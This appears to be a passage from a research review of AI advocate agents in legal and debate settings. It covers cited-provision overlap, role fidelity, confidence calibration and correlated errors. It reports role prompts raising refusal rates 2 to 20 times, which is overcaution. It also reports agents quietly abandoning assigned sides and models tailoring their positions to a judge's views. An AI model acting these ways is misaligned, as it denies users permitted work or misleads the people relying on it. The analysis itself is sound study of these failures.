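One likely reason the human annotators saw such a large difference between defence and prosecution is the instruction to rebut counterarguments. An attorney who answers a damaging fact has to mention it, so it counts as included and the favourability score falls. For example, the seller's agent in the case of the late packaging machine might write that the buyer set a deadline on 2 March but gave the seller far too little time. In a fact count, this brief would score like a neutral summary because it mentions the damaging email, but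 a human reader would notice immediately that it favours the seller. The annotators may have responded to this kind of framing, which Cho and colleagues' count of facts doesn't measure.

A developer who wants an advocate has little need to separate the effect of the role from that of the task, because a real system would include both. Cho and colleagues, however, warn that models will slant summaries once they infer a user's profession. In that case nobody has asked for a one-sided text, so the warning would need evidence that a role label alone changes which facts and legal provisions a model selects.

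Describing a role can be enough to change what a model does. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that a law office might run on its own computers. When a request began with a short description of a role, such as assistant to a defence lawyer, the models refused 2 to 20 times as often as they did without it. But refusing to help is a different effect from choosing facts that suit a client.

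### Which articles each side cites

None of this shows whether opposed agents cite different law. Cho and colleagues told their models to omit references to statutes and case law from the extracted facts, and the reasoning items record arguments rather than article numbers. A direct count of the provisions that opposed agents cite is hard to find, although several systems come close to providing one.

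In *ASP2LJ* (2025), lawyer agents on both sides must support their claims with legal articles, judicial interpretations or precedents, and a judge scores how well they cite the law. Two lawyers could both score well whether they cited the same articles or different ones, so the score does not measure whether the assigned side changes which provisions a lawyer selects. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated criminal trial in which the prosecutor's agent cited several articles, while the human prosecutor had cited only one. This is one selected case, and it compares a model with a person on the same side.

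Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026), in *The biased co-counsel*, examined legal arguments in more detail, but again on one side only. They told GPT-5 to act as an experienced Greek defence lawyer in an invented rape case and ran it 30 times each with a woman, a man and a transgender woman as the accuser, changing nothing else. The legal arguments were broadly similar across the three versions, but the suggested motives for a false accusation varied a lot. Pressure from a partner or family appeared in 28 of the 30 runs with a woman and 18 of the 30 with a man, while career sabotage appeared in 8 and 26 respectively. The prompt tied the model to particular articles, which probably kept the legal arguments alike. But the model often overlooked the consent standard in current Greek law and relied on outdated ideas about how victims behave. Counting citations would miss this, because a brief can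 cite the right article and still misapply it.

The civil court simulation by Chen and colleagues varied the strength of each side in 30 Chinese cases. A model scored each simulated judgment against the real one. The overall score was 5.47 in the standard setup, 5.82 when the plaintiff had a stronger prompt and 4.91 when the defendant did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff makes the claims and remedies easier for the judge to organise. When the defendant was stronger, the score for the judgment's legal basis fell from 5.77 to 5.47, which suggests that the parties have some influence on the law used in the judgment. But this score measures the quality of the judge's text, so it doesn't show which articles either party cited.

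They also told the judge to be formalist, focus on substance, show empathy or be impatient. Each instruction lowered the overall score, to 4.84 for the formalist judge and 4.57 for the substantive one. So a few words about attitude can change a judgment, even though these roles favour neither party. Removing the statute search tool lowered the score to 5.09, a change about as large as the gain from a stronger plaintiff. With only 30 cases and no error bars, the exact order of these effects may not replicate.

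### Measuring the overlap

A simple way to compare two lists of provisions is Jaccard overlap, the number of provisions on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. In the case of the late packaging machine, the buyer's agent cited Articles 33, 49 and 74 of the sales convention, and the seller's agent cited 33, 77 and 79. Of the five different articles cited, only Article 33 is on both lists, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2.

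The low overlap between the two agents' lists may not be due to their assigned sides. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different list each time. Suppose the developer runs the buyer's agent again and it cites Articles 25 (which defines a fundamental breach), 49 and 74. The two buyer runs share two of four articles, an overlap of 0.5, so the role does seem to make a difference. If the second run instead cites Articles 25, 33 and 45 (which lists the buyer's remedies), the overlap between the two buyer runs is 0.2. The buyer's lists then differ from each other as much as from the seller's list, so the low overlap between buyer and seller is not evidence that the role made a difference.

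The number to report is therefore a difference:

role effect = average overlap between runs of the same role − average overlap between runs of opposed roles

In the first version of the example, the two buyer runs overlap with the seller's list by 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.1. Assuming the seller's runs are as consistent as the buyer's, the role effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In the second version, both buyer runs overlap with the seller's list by 0.2, so the effect is 0. A real test would need many runs for each side.

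Models can disagree considerably about which law applies even when none is assigned a side. *Place Matters* (2025) asked three models for the most relevant law in legal scenarios set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. All three named the same law about 40% of the time and the same specific provision only 8% of the time. Copies of one model would probably agree more often. But if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent run on different models, someone comparing them could easily mistake this disagreement for an effect of their roles.

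The length of the lists also affects the overlap. If the seller cites three articles and the buyer cites those three plus nine more, the overlap is only 0.25, although the seller cited nothing that the buyer missed. Length may well depend on the role. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words and its summaries with no role averaged 337. The simplest remedy is to ask every agent for the same number of provisions. An agent that stops arguing for its side without saying so would also distort the result by raising the overlap.

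When opposed agents' citations overlap little, the two agents can cover more of the relevant law together, as defenders of opposition promise. Suppose a careful lawyer would consider six articles in the dispute: 33, 47, 49, 74, 77 and 79. Each agent cites three of them, but together they cite five, so joint coverage rises from 50% to 83%. A second run of the buyer's agent that cited 25, 49 and 74 would have added nothing from the lawyer's list.

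Both agents still miss Article 47, which may decide the case. Joint coverage gives it the same weight as each of the other five articles. An increase in coverage is also weak evidence about the provisions that both agents tend to miss. Coverage rises because the roles lead the agents to different articles, such as damages articles for the buyer's side and excuse articles for the seller's, but neither role leads especially to Article 47.

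But one shared omission isn't evidence of a shared blind spot. If each agent had picked three of the six articles at random, an average of 1.5 would have been missing from both lists, and only one was. To show that copies of a model share gaps, a researcher would have to find that, across many disputes, both sides omit the same kinds of provision more often than would happen by chance, given how many articles each side cites.

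### A model without a role is not a neutral baseline

An advocate's slant can be measured against the same model with no role only if that model has no slant of its own. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found what they call a prosecutorial default in an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences, and asked for a legal memo and a score out of 100 for whether to prosecute, where scores above 50 favoured filing charges. They varied the suspect's name and race, the level of detail in the prompt, and whether the model was helping a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. For each report they also wrote a version with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to a serious constitutional violation. The model wrote more than 140,000 memos.

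With a detailed defence prompt and no flaw in the case, the average score was about 74. Changing the role to prosecutor added 6.6 points. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only 4 to 6 points, but a severe flaw lowered it by 35. So under both roles, the score stayed on the prosecution's side of the scale (above 50) unless the case had a severe flaw, and sometimes even then.

The role had a clearer effect on the language. More than 40% of the detailed prosecutor memos used words about public safety, compared with about 20% of the defence memos, which mentioned rehabilitation more often. This fits the Swiss results, where the role also seemed to affect the framing more than the underlying content. The evidence here is only a keyword search, which counted "risk" and "order" as words about public safety.

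Pulvino and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the high scores as a bias that survives a defence prompt, because the defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do. In one drug case, the model predicted in its defence memo that the prosecution was "likely to file" although the substance hadn't tested positive for cocaine. That may be a poor forecast, but a defence lawyer can expect charges without wanting them. The model also had only the police's account of each arrest, which isn't neutral. The stronger evidence of bias is that moderate flaws mattered little, even though they included problems that could make evidence unreliable or inadmissible. Because every prompt gave the user a side, the experiment doesn't show how the model behaves with no role.

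Cho and colleagues did test summaries with no assigned role, and in criminal law the facts those summaries selected leaned towards the defence. They suggest that an untailored summary may follow the party that is seeking relief or defending itself against charges. The two experiments used different models, tasks and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to speak of a single default. The title of *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) indicates that researchers who work on predicting verdicts worry about a lean towards guilt. A model might lean towards conviction when it reads a police report, towards the appellant when it summarises an appeal, and towards neither party when it reads a contract.

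Spamann's method compares two opposed roles, so it can show whether the assigned side matters even if nobody knows where neutral is. Determining which side is further from the truth still requires an outside standard, such as a list by lawyers who have read the whole file.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment would start with a few hundred disputes and the parties' full files. Court decisions are less suitable because they record only the facts that nobody disputed or that someone proved. Before any model runs, lawyers would list the facts and provisions that matter in each dispute and label each item as helping the claimant, the respondent, both or neither. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) has a useful format for the facts, representing a case as a set of "factors" that each favour either the plaintiff or the defendant by definition. The flood would be a factor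 for the seller, and Article 47 would need the label "both".

The prompts would then separate the role from the task. Some agents would be told only that they are the buyer's lawyer and asked to list the provisions a court should consider. Others would get no role but would be asked to make the strongest case for the buyer. A third group would get both the role and the instruction to argue, a fourth would get neither, and the same setup would be repeated for the seller. Cho and colleagues' worry about models that infer a user's profession would be justified if the role alone changes the list, but much weaker if the list changes only when agents are asked to argue.

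All agents would use the same model, cite the same number of provisions and run at least ten times per dispute. A program can compare the article numbers, but people would have to check the facts and whether the agent applied each article correctly. They should do this without knowing the agent's role, so someone should first remove phrases that reveal the role, such as "my client".

The most useful experiment would compare pairs of runs: a buyer with a seller, two buyers, two sellers, and two agents with no role or side. If the opposed pairs cover more of the lawyers' list than the neutral pairs, assigning sides helps to find the law. If they cover more but keep missing some items that the neutral pairs also miss, assigning sides adds variety without filling those gaps. Repeating the runs with a search tool would show whether the gaps come from missing information.

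Pulvino and colleagues asked for a list of "Statutes Consulted" with every memo, but they analysed the scores and the language of the memos, not the statutes. Comparing those lists by role would be an easier first step, since the data already exist. It would probably understate the effect of real advocacy, because the defence prompts asked for a forecast and the model is old. But with 30 runs of every report, it could at least show how much the lists vary when the role stays the same.

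## Whether models keep to the side they are given

Suppose a developer tells an agent to defend the seller in the dispute over the late packaging machine, but the agent reads the file, concludes that the flood is a poor excuse, and writes that the seller should probably pay. The judge then has two briefs for the buyer and none for the seller. An agent can also abandon its side less openly, by defending the seller so weakly that its brief helps the buyer.

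Either way, the system loses the opposition it depends on. But the agent may be right about the flood, and in most other settings people want a model to refuse to defend a falsehood. Role fidelity, meaning how far an agent's text supports its assigned side, therefore doesn't measure quality, because low fidelity can come from honesty or from a bias against a side that deserves to be heard.

### Political statements with a fact-check attached

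*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Dietrich's system, TRUST, rates political statements, such as the claim that the death penalty deters violent crime. Three agents read each statement and its fact-check report. The critical agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) looks for weaknesses, the balanced one (GPT-5.2) considers only whether the statement is verifiable, and the charitable one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) gives it the benefit of the doubt. Each agent assessed 30 English statements five times each and explained its scores.

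Another model, Mistral Large, then labelled each explanation as an attempt to legitimise the statement, an attempt to delegitimise it, or neither. Its instructions were to judge the stance of the text and ignore particular words. By this test, the critical agent kept to its role in 80% of its texts, the balanced agent in 89% and the charitable agent in only 10%.

To show which way the failures went, Dietrich puts the roles on a scale, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1:

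directional drift = average of (role the text reads as − role assigned)

Of the 150 texts by the charitable agent, 69 read as critical, 66 as balanced and 15 as charitable. The average drift is therefore (69 × −2 + 66 × −1) / 150 = −1.36, where −2 would mean that every text had switched sides. The critical agent drifted by only +0.24. Dietrich also measures the average size of the drift regardless of direction, how far the failed charitable texts moved, and how much texts for the same role vary.

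The prompt probably caused much of the charitable agent's collapse. It also said that the fact-check always takes precedence, so an agent that turned against a refuted claim was following instructions. Dietrich then tried a revised prompt, which told the agent to look for a valid core even in statements that the fact-check contradicted. With this prompt, Claude kept the role in 39% of its texts. Whether it did so depended almost entirely on the score for factual quality that it gave the statement:

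| Agent's own factual rating | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lowest) | no texts | no texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% of 75 | 31% of 32 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% of 35 | 58% of 55 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% of 40 | 95% of 57 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 (verified) | no texts | no texts | 0% of 22 |

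(Another of Dietrich's tables puts four of Claude's texts under "verified", all of them charitable, and only 71 under "distorted".)

Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its assigned role. That may be true, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent rated the statement and wrote the text in the same run. If it rated a statement as distorted and then argued against it, that shows only that its text matched its rating. Ratings from people, or from a model with no assigned role, would make a better test.

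Dietrich also argues that contradicting facts weigh more heavily than supporting ones, since the critic kept its role for 78% of distorted statements and Claude's charitable agent for none. But this compares the critic's easy task with the charitable agent's hard one. When the critic had the hard task, criticising plausible statements, it also failed every time, so the two roles look about equally fragile.

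Mistral Large kept the charitable role in 67% of its texts, compared with 39% for Claude. Its lead ranged from 15 to 36 points across two languages and two fact-checking models. By Dietrich's figures, 57 of Claude's 92 failures read as critical, compared with 15 of Mistral's 48, and the rest read as balanced. Dietrich reasonably considers a critical text more harmful than a balanced one, since the critic's side is then argued twice. But Mistral also rated far fewer statements as distorted. With Claude's mix of ratings, it would have kept the role in about 55% of its texts, so nearly half of its lead comes from judging the same statements more kindly, which a charitable role arguably calls for.

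Dietrich had chosen Mistral as the classifier because it wasn't one of the original advocates, but in this comparison it was also the advocate and the model that merged the fact-checks into one report. Dietrich reports no human labels for checking its classifications. Thirty statements is also a small sample, and running each five times doesn't produce 150 independent results. Claude did worst on ten ideologically charged statements, where it kept to its assigned side in 18% of texts. Most of these statements defend positions of the American right, such as broad tariffs or ending diversity programmes, so it is hard to tell whether their factual claims or their politics led Claude to abandon that side.

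### When the instruction is simply to argue

Dietrich's agents had to assess a statement and lean one way. Models that only have to argue for a side keep to it far more reliably, even when the side is false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with a model that had to persuade them of a particular answer. The models abandoned a false answer in 8.0% of conversations and a true one in 1 of 1,467 conversations.

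All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 replaced it in the last experiment and made none in 702 conversations. By then the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still abandoned 4.6% of its false answers on the remaining ones. People given the same task followed the instruction less reliably than either model and conceded in 6.4% of conversations.

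Nearly half of GPT-4.5's concessions came from a single question, about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The correct answer is day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5. Some falsehoods are hard to defend for long without contradicting yourself. The concession rate also rose over a session, from 0.8% in a participant's first conversation to 9.0% in the fifth. Counting concessions misses some failures, though. In a separate check, Jones and colleagues found that models had failed to argue for their assigned answer in 3.5% of conversations, mostly without openly changing sides.

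These results suggest that a developer who wants a faithful advocate should ask the model to argue for a side rather than to write an assessment that favors it. But the two experiments also used different models and questions, and Dietrich's agents were given a fact-check, so the type of request may not fully explain the difference in results.

Models find it harder to keep to qualified positions than to strong ones. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had models argue about 112 debate propositions from five positions, ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A fresh run of the same model then read each text and picked the position it seemed to take. With GPT-5.4, this matched the assigned position at least 98% of the time for strong positions, but only about 14% of the time for plain "agree" and "disagree". Moderate texts were often read as extreme. Some of these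 mismatches may come from the reading rather than the writing, since Liu and colleagues found signs of drift in both. The problem still matters for legal work, where a good advocate often needs a qualified position. The seller, for example, might do best to admit the delay and dispute only the lost profit.

GPT-5.4 switched sides on some propositions. When it had to agree that people should stop using AI, some of its texts read as disagreement.

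Models drift from their assigned side more slowly in political role-play. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), a Republican agent and a Democratic agent debated with a third agent that had no party. Both partisans gradually moved towards the third agent's position, which the experimenters took to be the model's own. They did so even when the third agent was absent. In a debate on climate change in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent drifted towards the neutral one while the Democrat hardly moved. These agents were given a political identity, which is not quite an order to defend a position, so shifting position may not have broken any instruction. But a developer can't rely on party labels to produce two steady opponents.

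Two agents can also stop disagreeing without either conceding. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They worried that, because the model's training had encouraged truthfulness, the debaters would exploit ambiguous wording and end up making the same claim in different words. So the researchers had each debater argue from a broader story. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one debater had to argue as if supersonic airliners had never existed, and the other as if they had.

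### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

An agent may keep to its side and still argue it badly, perhaps because it "believes" the opposite. The same research group tested this a year earlier in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), where they treated a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to each model five times and then reworded it. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent under rewording, which left 145.

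The four models then debated each other on both sides of each question, under instructions never to concede. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the side they believed. They also won more often when arguing for that side in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

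This fits the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a large part in the result. In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever debater argued for it. If the judge and the debaters share most of their moral views, the side that the debaters believe will usually win.

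Some sides are also easier to defend than others. One dilemma is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. A model arguing against its belief has to defend deceiving a client, which would be hard whatever it believed. A cleaner test would compare how well two models defend the same answer when only one of them believes it.

Jones and colleagues ran a similar test on people, who answered every question themselves before learning which answer to defend. In the final conversations, people succeeded 50% of the time when they argued for their own answer and 48% when they argued against it. Whether the assigned answer was true mattered more, especially for people arguing against their own answer. People arguing for their own answer succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. Those arguing against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time if the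 assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false, so people succeeded least often when defending a false answer they had rejected. The groups were small, with 123 conversations in all.

Carro and colleagues found the opposite when they compared single arguments. They gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues tentatively point to research on people, whose lies take more mental effort and are often longer and more elaborate, but they doubt that this applies to models. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs more support. The model defending the honest trainer can appeal to a rule that everyone accepts, while its opponent has to find reasons and examples.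 That would also explain why better arguments lost more debates, since the judge could rate the case for lying highly and still reject it.

Letting models choose their side would not guarantee that they argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. Without that description, it rarely departed from its earlier answers.

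### How sure an advocate says it is

A judge who can't check the arguments might look at how confident each advocate is. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether that confidence is informative. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, with three speeches per side. After each speech, both models privately rated their own chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100 and average 50, even when one model is much stronger.

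| Debate | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

The models' average estimate of their chances of winning started too high and rose as they read more of the other side's case. By the end of 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Telling the models the true odds removed the initial overconfidence but not the rise. One copy of a model may sensibly raise its estimate after a good exchange, but then the other should lower its own. The AI judges disagreed with each other and were sometimes inconsistent in their own verdicts, but this result doesn't depend on who won.

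Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study of American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates varied much more than the models' opening estimates, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this to mean that people adjust more to the situation. The average human estimate was still 15 points too high, so the models' distinctive fault may be that they give nearly the same estimate every time.

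That uniformity makes an advocate's confidence poor evidence. How much a judge should learn from any statement depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the side is right ÷ chance of the statement if the side is wrong)

If the buyer's agent would claim to be 85% sure whether or not the buyer is right, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge should ignore it. This is true even if the seller's agent claims only 80%. The models in this experiment were also estimating their chance of winning rather than of being right, and an advocate can expect to win with a bad case.

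Nobody seems to have rerun these debates on models from 2026, but research from that year on round-table debate, where agents have no assigned side, suggests that the problem persists. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents stated an average confidence of 99.5 when their first answers were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model averaged 98.1 on hard arithmetic problems while getting 14.4% right, and discussion made confidence a worse guide to correctness than when agents reviewed their own answers alone. Agents in the two-model debates of *CRAwDAD* (2025) tended to become much more confident when an opponent persuaded them, but no less confident when they successfully defended their answer, so confidence after a debate may mostly reflect the fact that the debate has ended.

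Some remedies help a little. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate, though it still started at 67. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training agents to state calibrated confidence, again without assigned sides. Asking the advocate for an honest estimate after the debate is risky, because debating can change what a model says it believes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted after persuasion with relevant facts.

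A concession gives a judge much better evidence than a confidence score does. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, models were more than a hundred times as likely to abandon a false answer as a true one. The lack of a concession is weak evidence, since even GPT-4.5 usually defended false answers to the end. A developer who forbids concessions, or uses a model that never makes them, gets a more faithful advocate but loses this signal. The developer could keep both by having the advocate argue its side in full while a separate run with no role reads the same file and reports whether the case is sound.

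## Whether opposed roles make different mistakes

Two agents can stick to opposite sides and still be wrong about the same things. One agent is a useful check on another only where it is right and the other is wrong, so its usefulness depends on how many of the other's errors it repeats.

### What correlation costs

Suppose two agents are each wrong on a share p of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of cases. In practice the share is usually higher, and phi (φ) measures by how much:

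φ = (share of cases where both are wrong − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Phi is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. Rearranging the definition gives the cost of correlation:

share of cases where both are wrong = p² + φp(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives p + φ(1 − p), the share of one agent's errors that the other repeats. The results below are for agents that are wrong 20% of the time. The two higher values of φ come from an experiment with assigned roles, described later.

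| φ | Cases where both are wrong | One agent's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.516 | 12% | 61% |
| 0.858 | 18% | 89% |

If two agents' errors were independent, one agent would be right on four out of five of the other's errors. With an error correlation (φ) of 0.858, it is right on only one in nine.

If the agents have different error rates, p² becomes the product of the two rates, and p(1 − p) becomes √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)). Phi then can't reach 1, because the worse agent must make some errors that the other doesn't.

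In forced-side debate, the developer assigns a question's two possible answers to different agents, so exactly one agent is always wrong and φ is −1 by design. That value doesn't show whether the agents are good checks on each other. The measure is informative only for something both agents could get right, such as a verdict they are free to choose or a provision they could mention, like Article 47, which both briefs on the late machine omitted. The experiments so far mostly measure verdicts, so they are indirect evidence about such omissions.

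### Different models, same wrong answers

The largest datasets on correlated errors involve models with no assigned role. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where questions had four options, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

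Unlike φ, this measure shows whether two models are wrong in the same way, regardless of how often they are wrong together. This matters because a judge gets at least some warning when two agents give different wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions that both missed. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rose to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8. It is therefore hard to say in general which factor matters most, but using models from two companies does not guarantee different mistakes.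 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the researchers also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

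similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The measure of observed agreement uses the probability that each model gave to each option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. A similarity of 0 means two models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracies would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to the Mamba architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

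Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong in the same way. The fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that comes from the key. Most of the models in these datasets also date from 2024 or earlier.

The judge may also share the agents' errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher grades to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

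### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Developers often assign roles to copies of one model, which raises the question of whether the roles alone can make the copies err differently. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measures this most directly. Three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat, judged whether a set of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejected a claim mainly when the evidence clearly contradicted it or was missing. The domain expert checked names, quantities and whether the evidence covered every part of the claim. Each agent gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise its verdict.

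These roles are weaker than those in a forced-side debate. The prompts push the agents towards accepting or rejecting claims, but each agent chooses its own verdict, so φ is informative. Ji used 1,950 claims from six datasets and ran every claim in all six speaking orders.

| Dataset | What the agents checked | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
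| Composed | Four joined Wikipedia claims, all of which must hold | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims with subtle edits | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| RAGTruth | Text written from retrieved documents | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their sources | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |
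| All six | | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 |

On WiCE, the sceptical role seems to have reduced shared errors. The panel was wrong on 19% of these claims. If each agent was wrong on about 20%, the expert repeated 94% of the advocate's errors and the sceptic 43%. The expert and the sceptic used the same model and evidence, so the gap must come from their prompts. This is the best evidence that copies of one model can make different mistakes when one of them has an opposing role. On HaluEval and Composed, however, the sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's nearly as much as the expert's did, or more.

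The very high figures for Composed probably arise more because the agents are all strict than because they lack the same knowledge. Half the claims in that dataset were supported, and the panel accepted only 3.8% of those. Agents that reject almost every claim will all be wrong about the supported half, regardless of what they know.

A low φ can be misleading for a similar reason. An agent that accepts every claim and one that rejects every claim never make the same mistake, but neither is useful. A sceptic can lower φ just by rejecting good claims that the other agents accept. Ji doesn't report each role's accuracy, so we can't tell how often the sceptic on WiCE was right where the advocate was wrong.

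Ji's attempts to improve the prompts suggest that the panel was already sceptical enough. Ji tested the original prompts and seven rewritten versions on 120 claims from all six datasets. The best version instructed the sceptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2% because the panel gave the right verdict on seven claims where it had previously abstained. This gain is uncertain because rerunning the original prompts could change the score by more than 3 points. No version produced the right verdict on 49 claims, and 40 of these were supported claims that the panel rejected. Perhaps ten came from Composed, which contributed 20 claims to the test.

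The panel's voting rule also wasted some of its diversity, because any two agents could settle the verdict and the sceptic could use its veto only if there was no majority. On WiCE and SciFact, where the sceptic was most independent, the advocate and the expert made nearly the same errors and could outvote it. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) distinguishes coverage, where at least one model gets the answer right, from selection, where the rule for combining answers picks that answer. A sceptical role may improve coverage, but a majority vote can still reject the right answer.

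### Specialists instead of opponents

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) tested roles that differed but were not designed to oppose each other. One model played a panel of five medical specialists who each proposed diagnoses, challenged each other and voted. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation between two agents' errors was 0.690 when they had the same persona and 0.648 when they had different ones. With a version of Google's Gemma 4, the correlations were 0.667 and 0.644. The confidence intervals overlap for both models.

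These changes are tiny. If the errors were yes/no and each agent was wrong 20% of the time, a different persona would reduce the share of repeated errors from 75% to 72%. Coburn and colleagues call this measurable decorrelation, which is generous given how much the errors still overlap. They also ran the same persona more than once, which provides a baseline that Ji's result lacks. Even two runs of an identical prompt didn't make exactly the same errors, so some of the difference between any two roles is random.

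The panel still found more of the correct diagnoses. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it listed 60.7% of them, compared with 53.1% for a single agent and 53.7% for a majority vote over 35 runs. But the share of proposed diagnoses that were correct fell for five of the eight models tested. So a little diversity may be useful when the aim is to list possibilities, such as when lawyers search for relevant provisions. However, the agents also discussed the cases and added anything urgent they had missed, so the personas may not have caused the improvement.

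The sceptical role in Ji's experiment had a much larger effect on some datasets than these personas did. This may be because a sceptic is supposed to look for what an advocate overlooks, whereas a cardiologist and a neurologist have no particular reason to disagree about a case.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

When two agents agree, a developer may take the answer as confirmed and skip human review. Whether that is sensible depends on φ, the correlation between the agents' errors. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. This falls to 85% at a φ of 0.516 and to 81% at 0.858, barely better than one agent alone.

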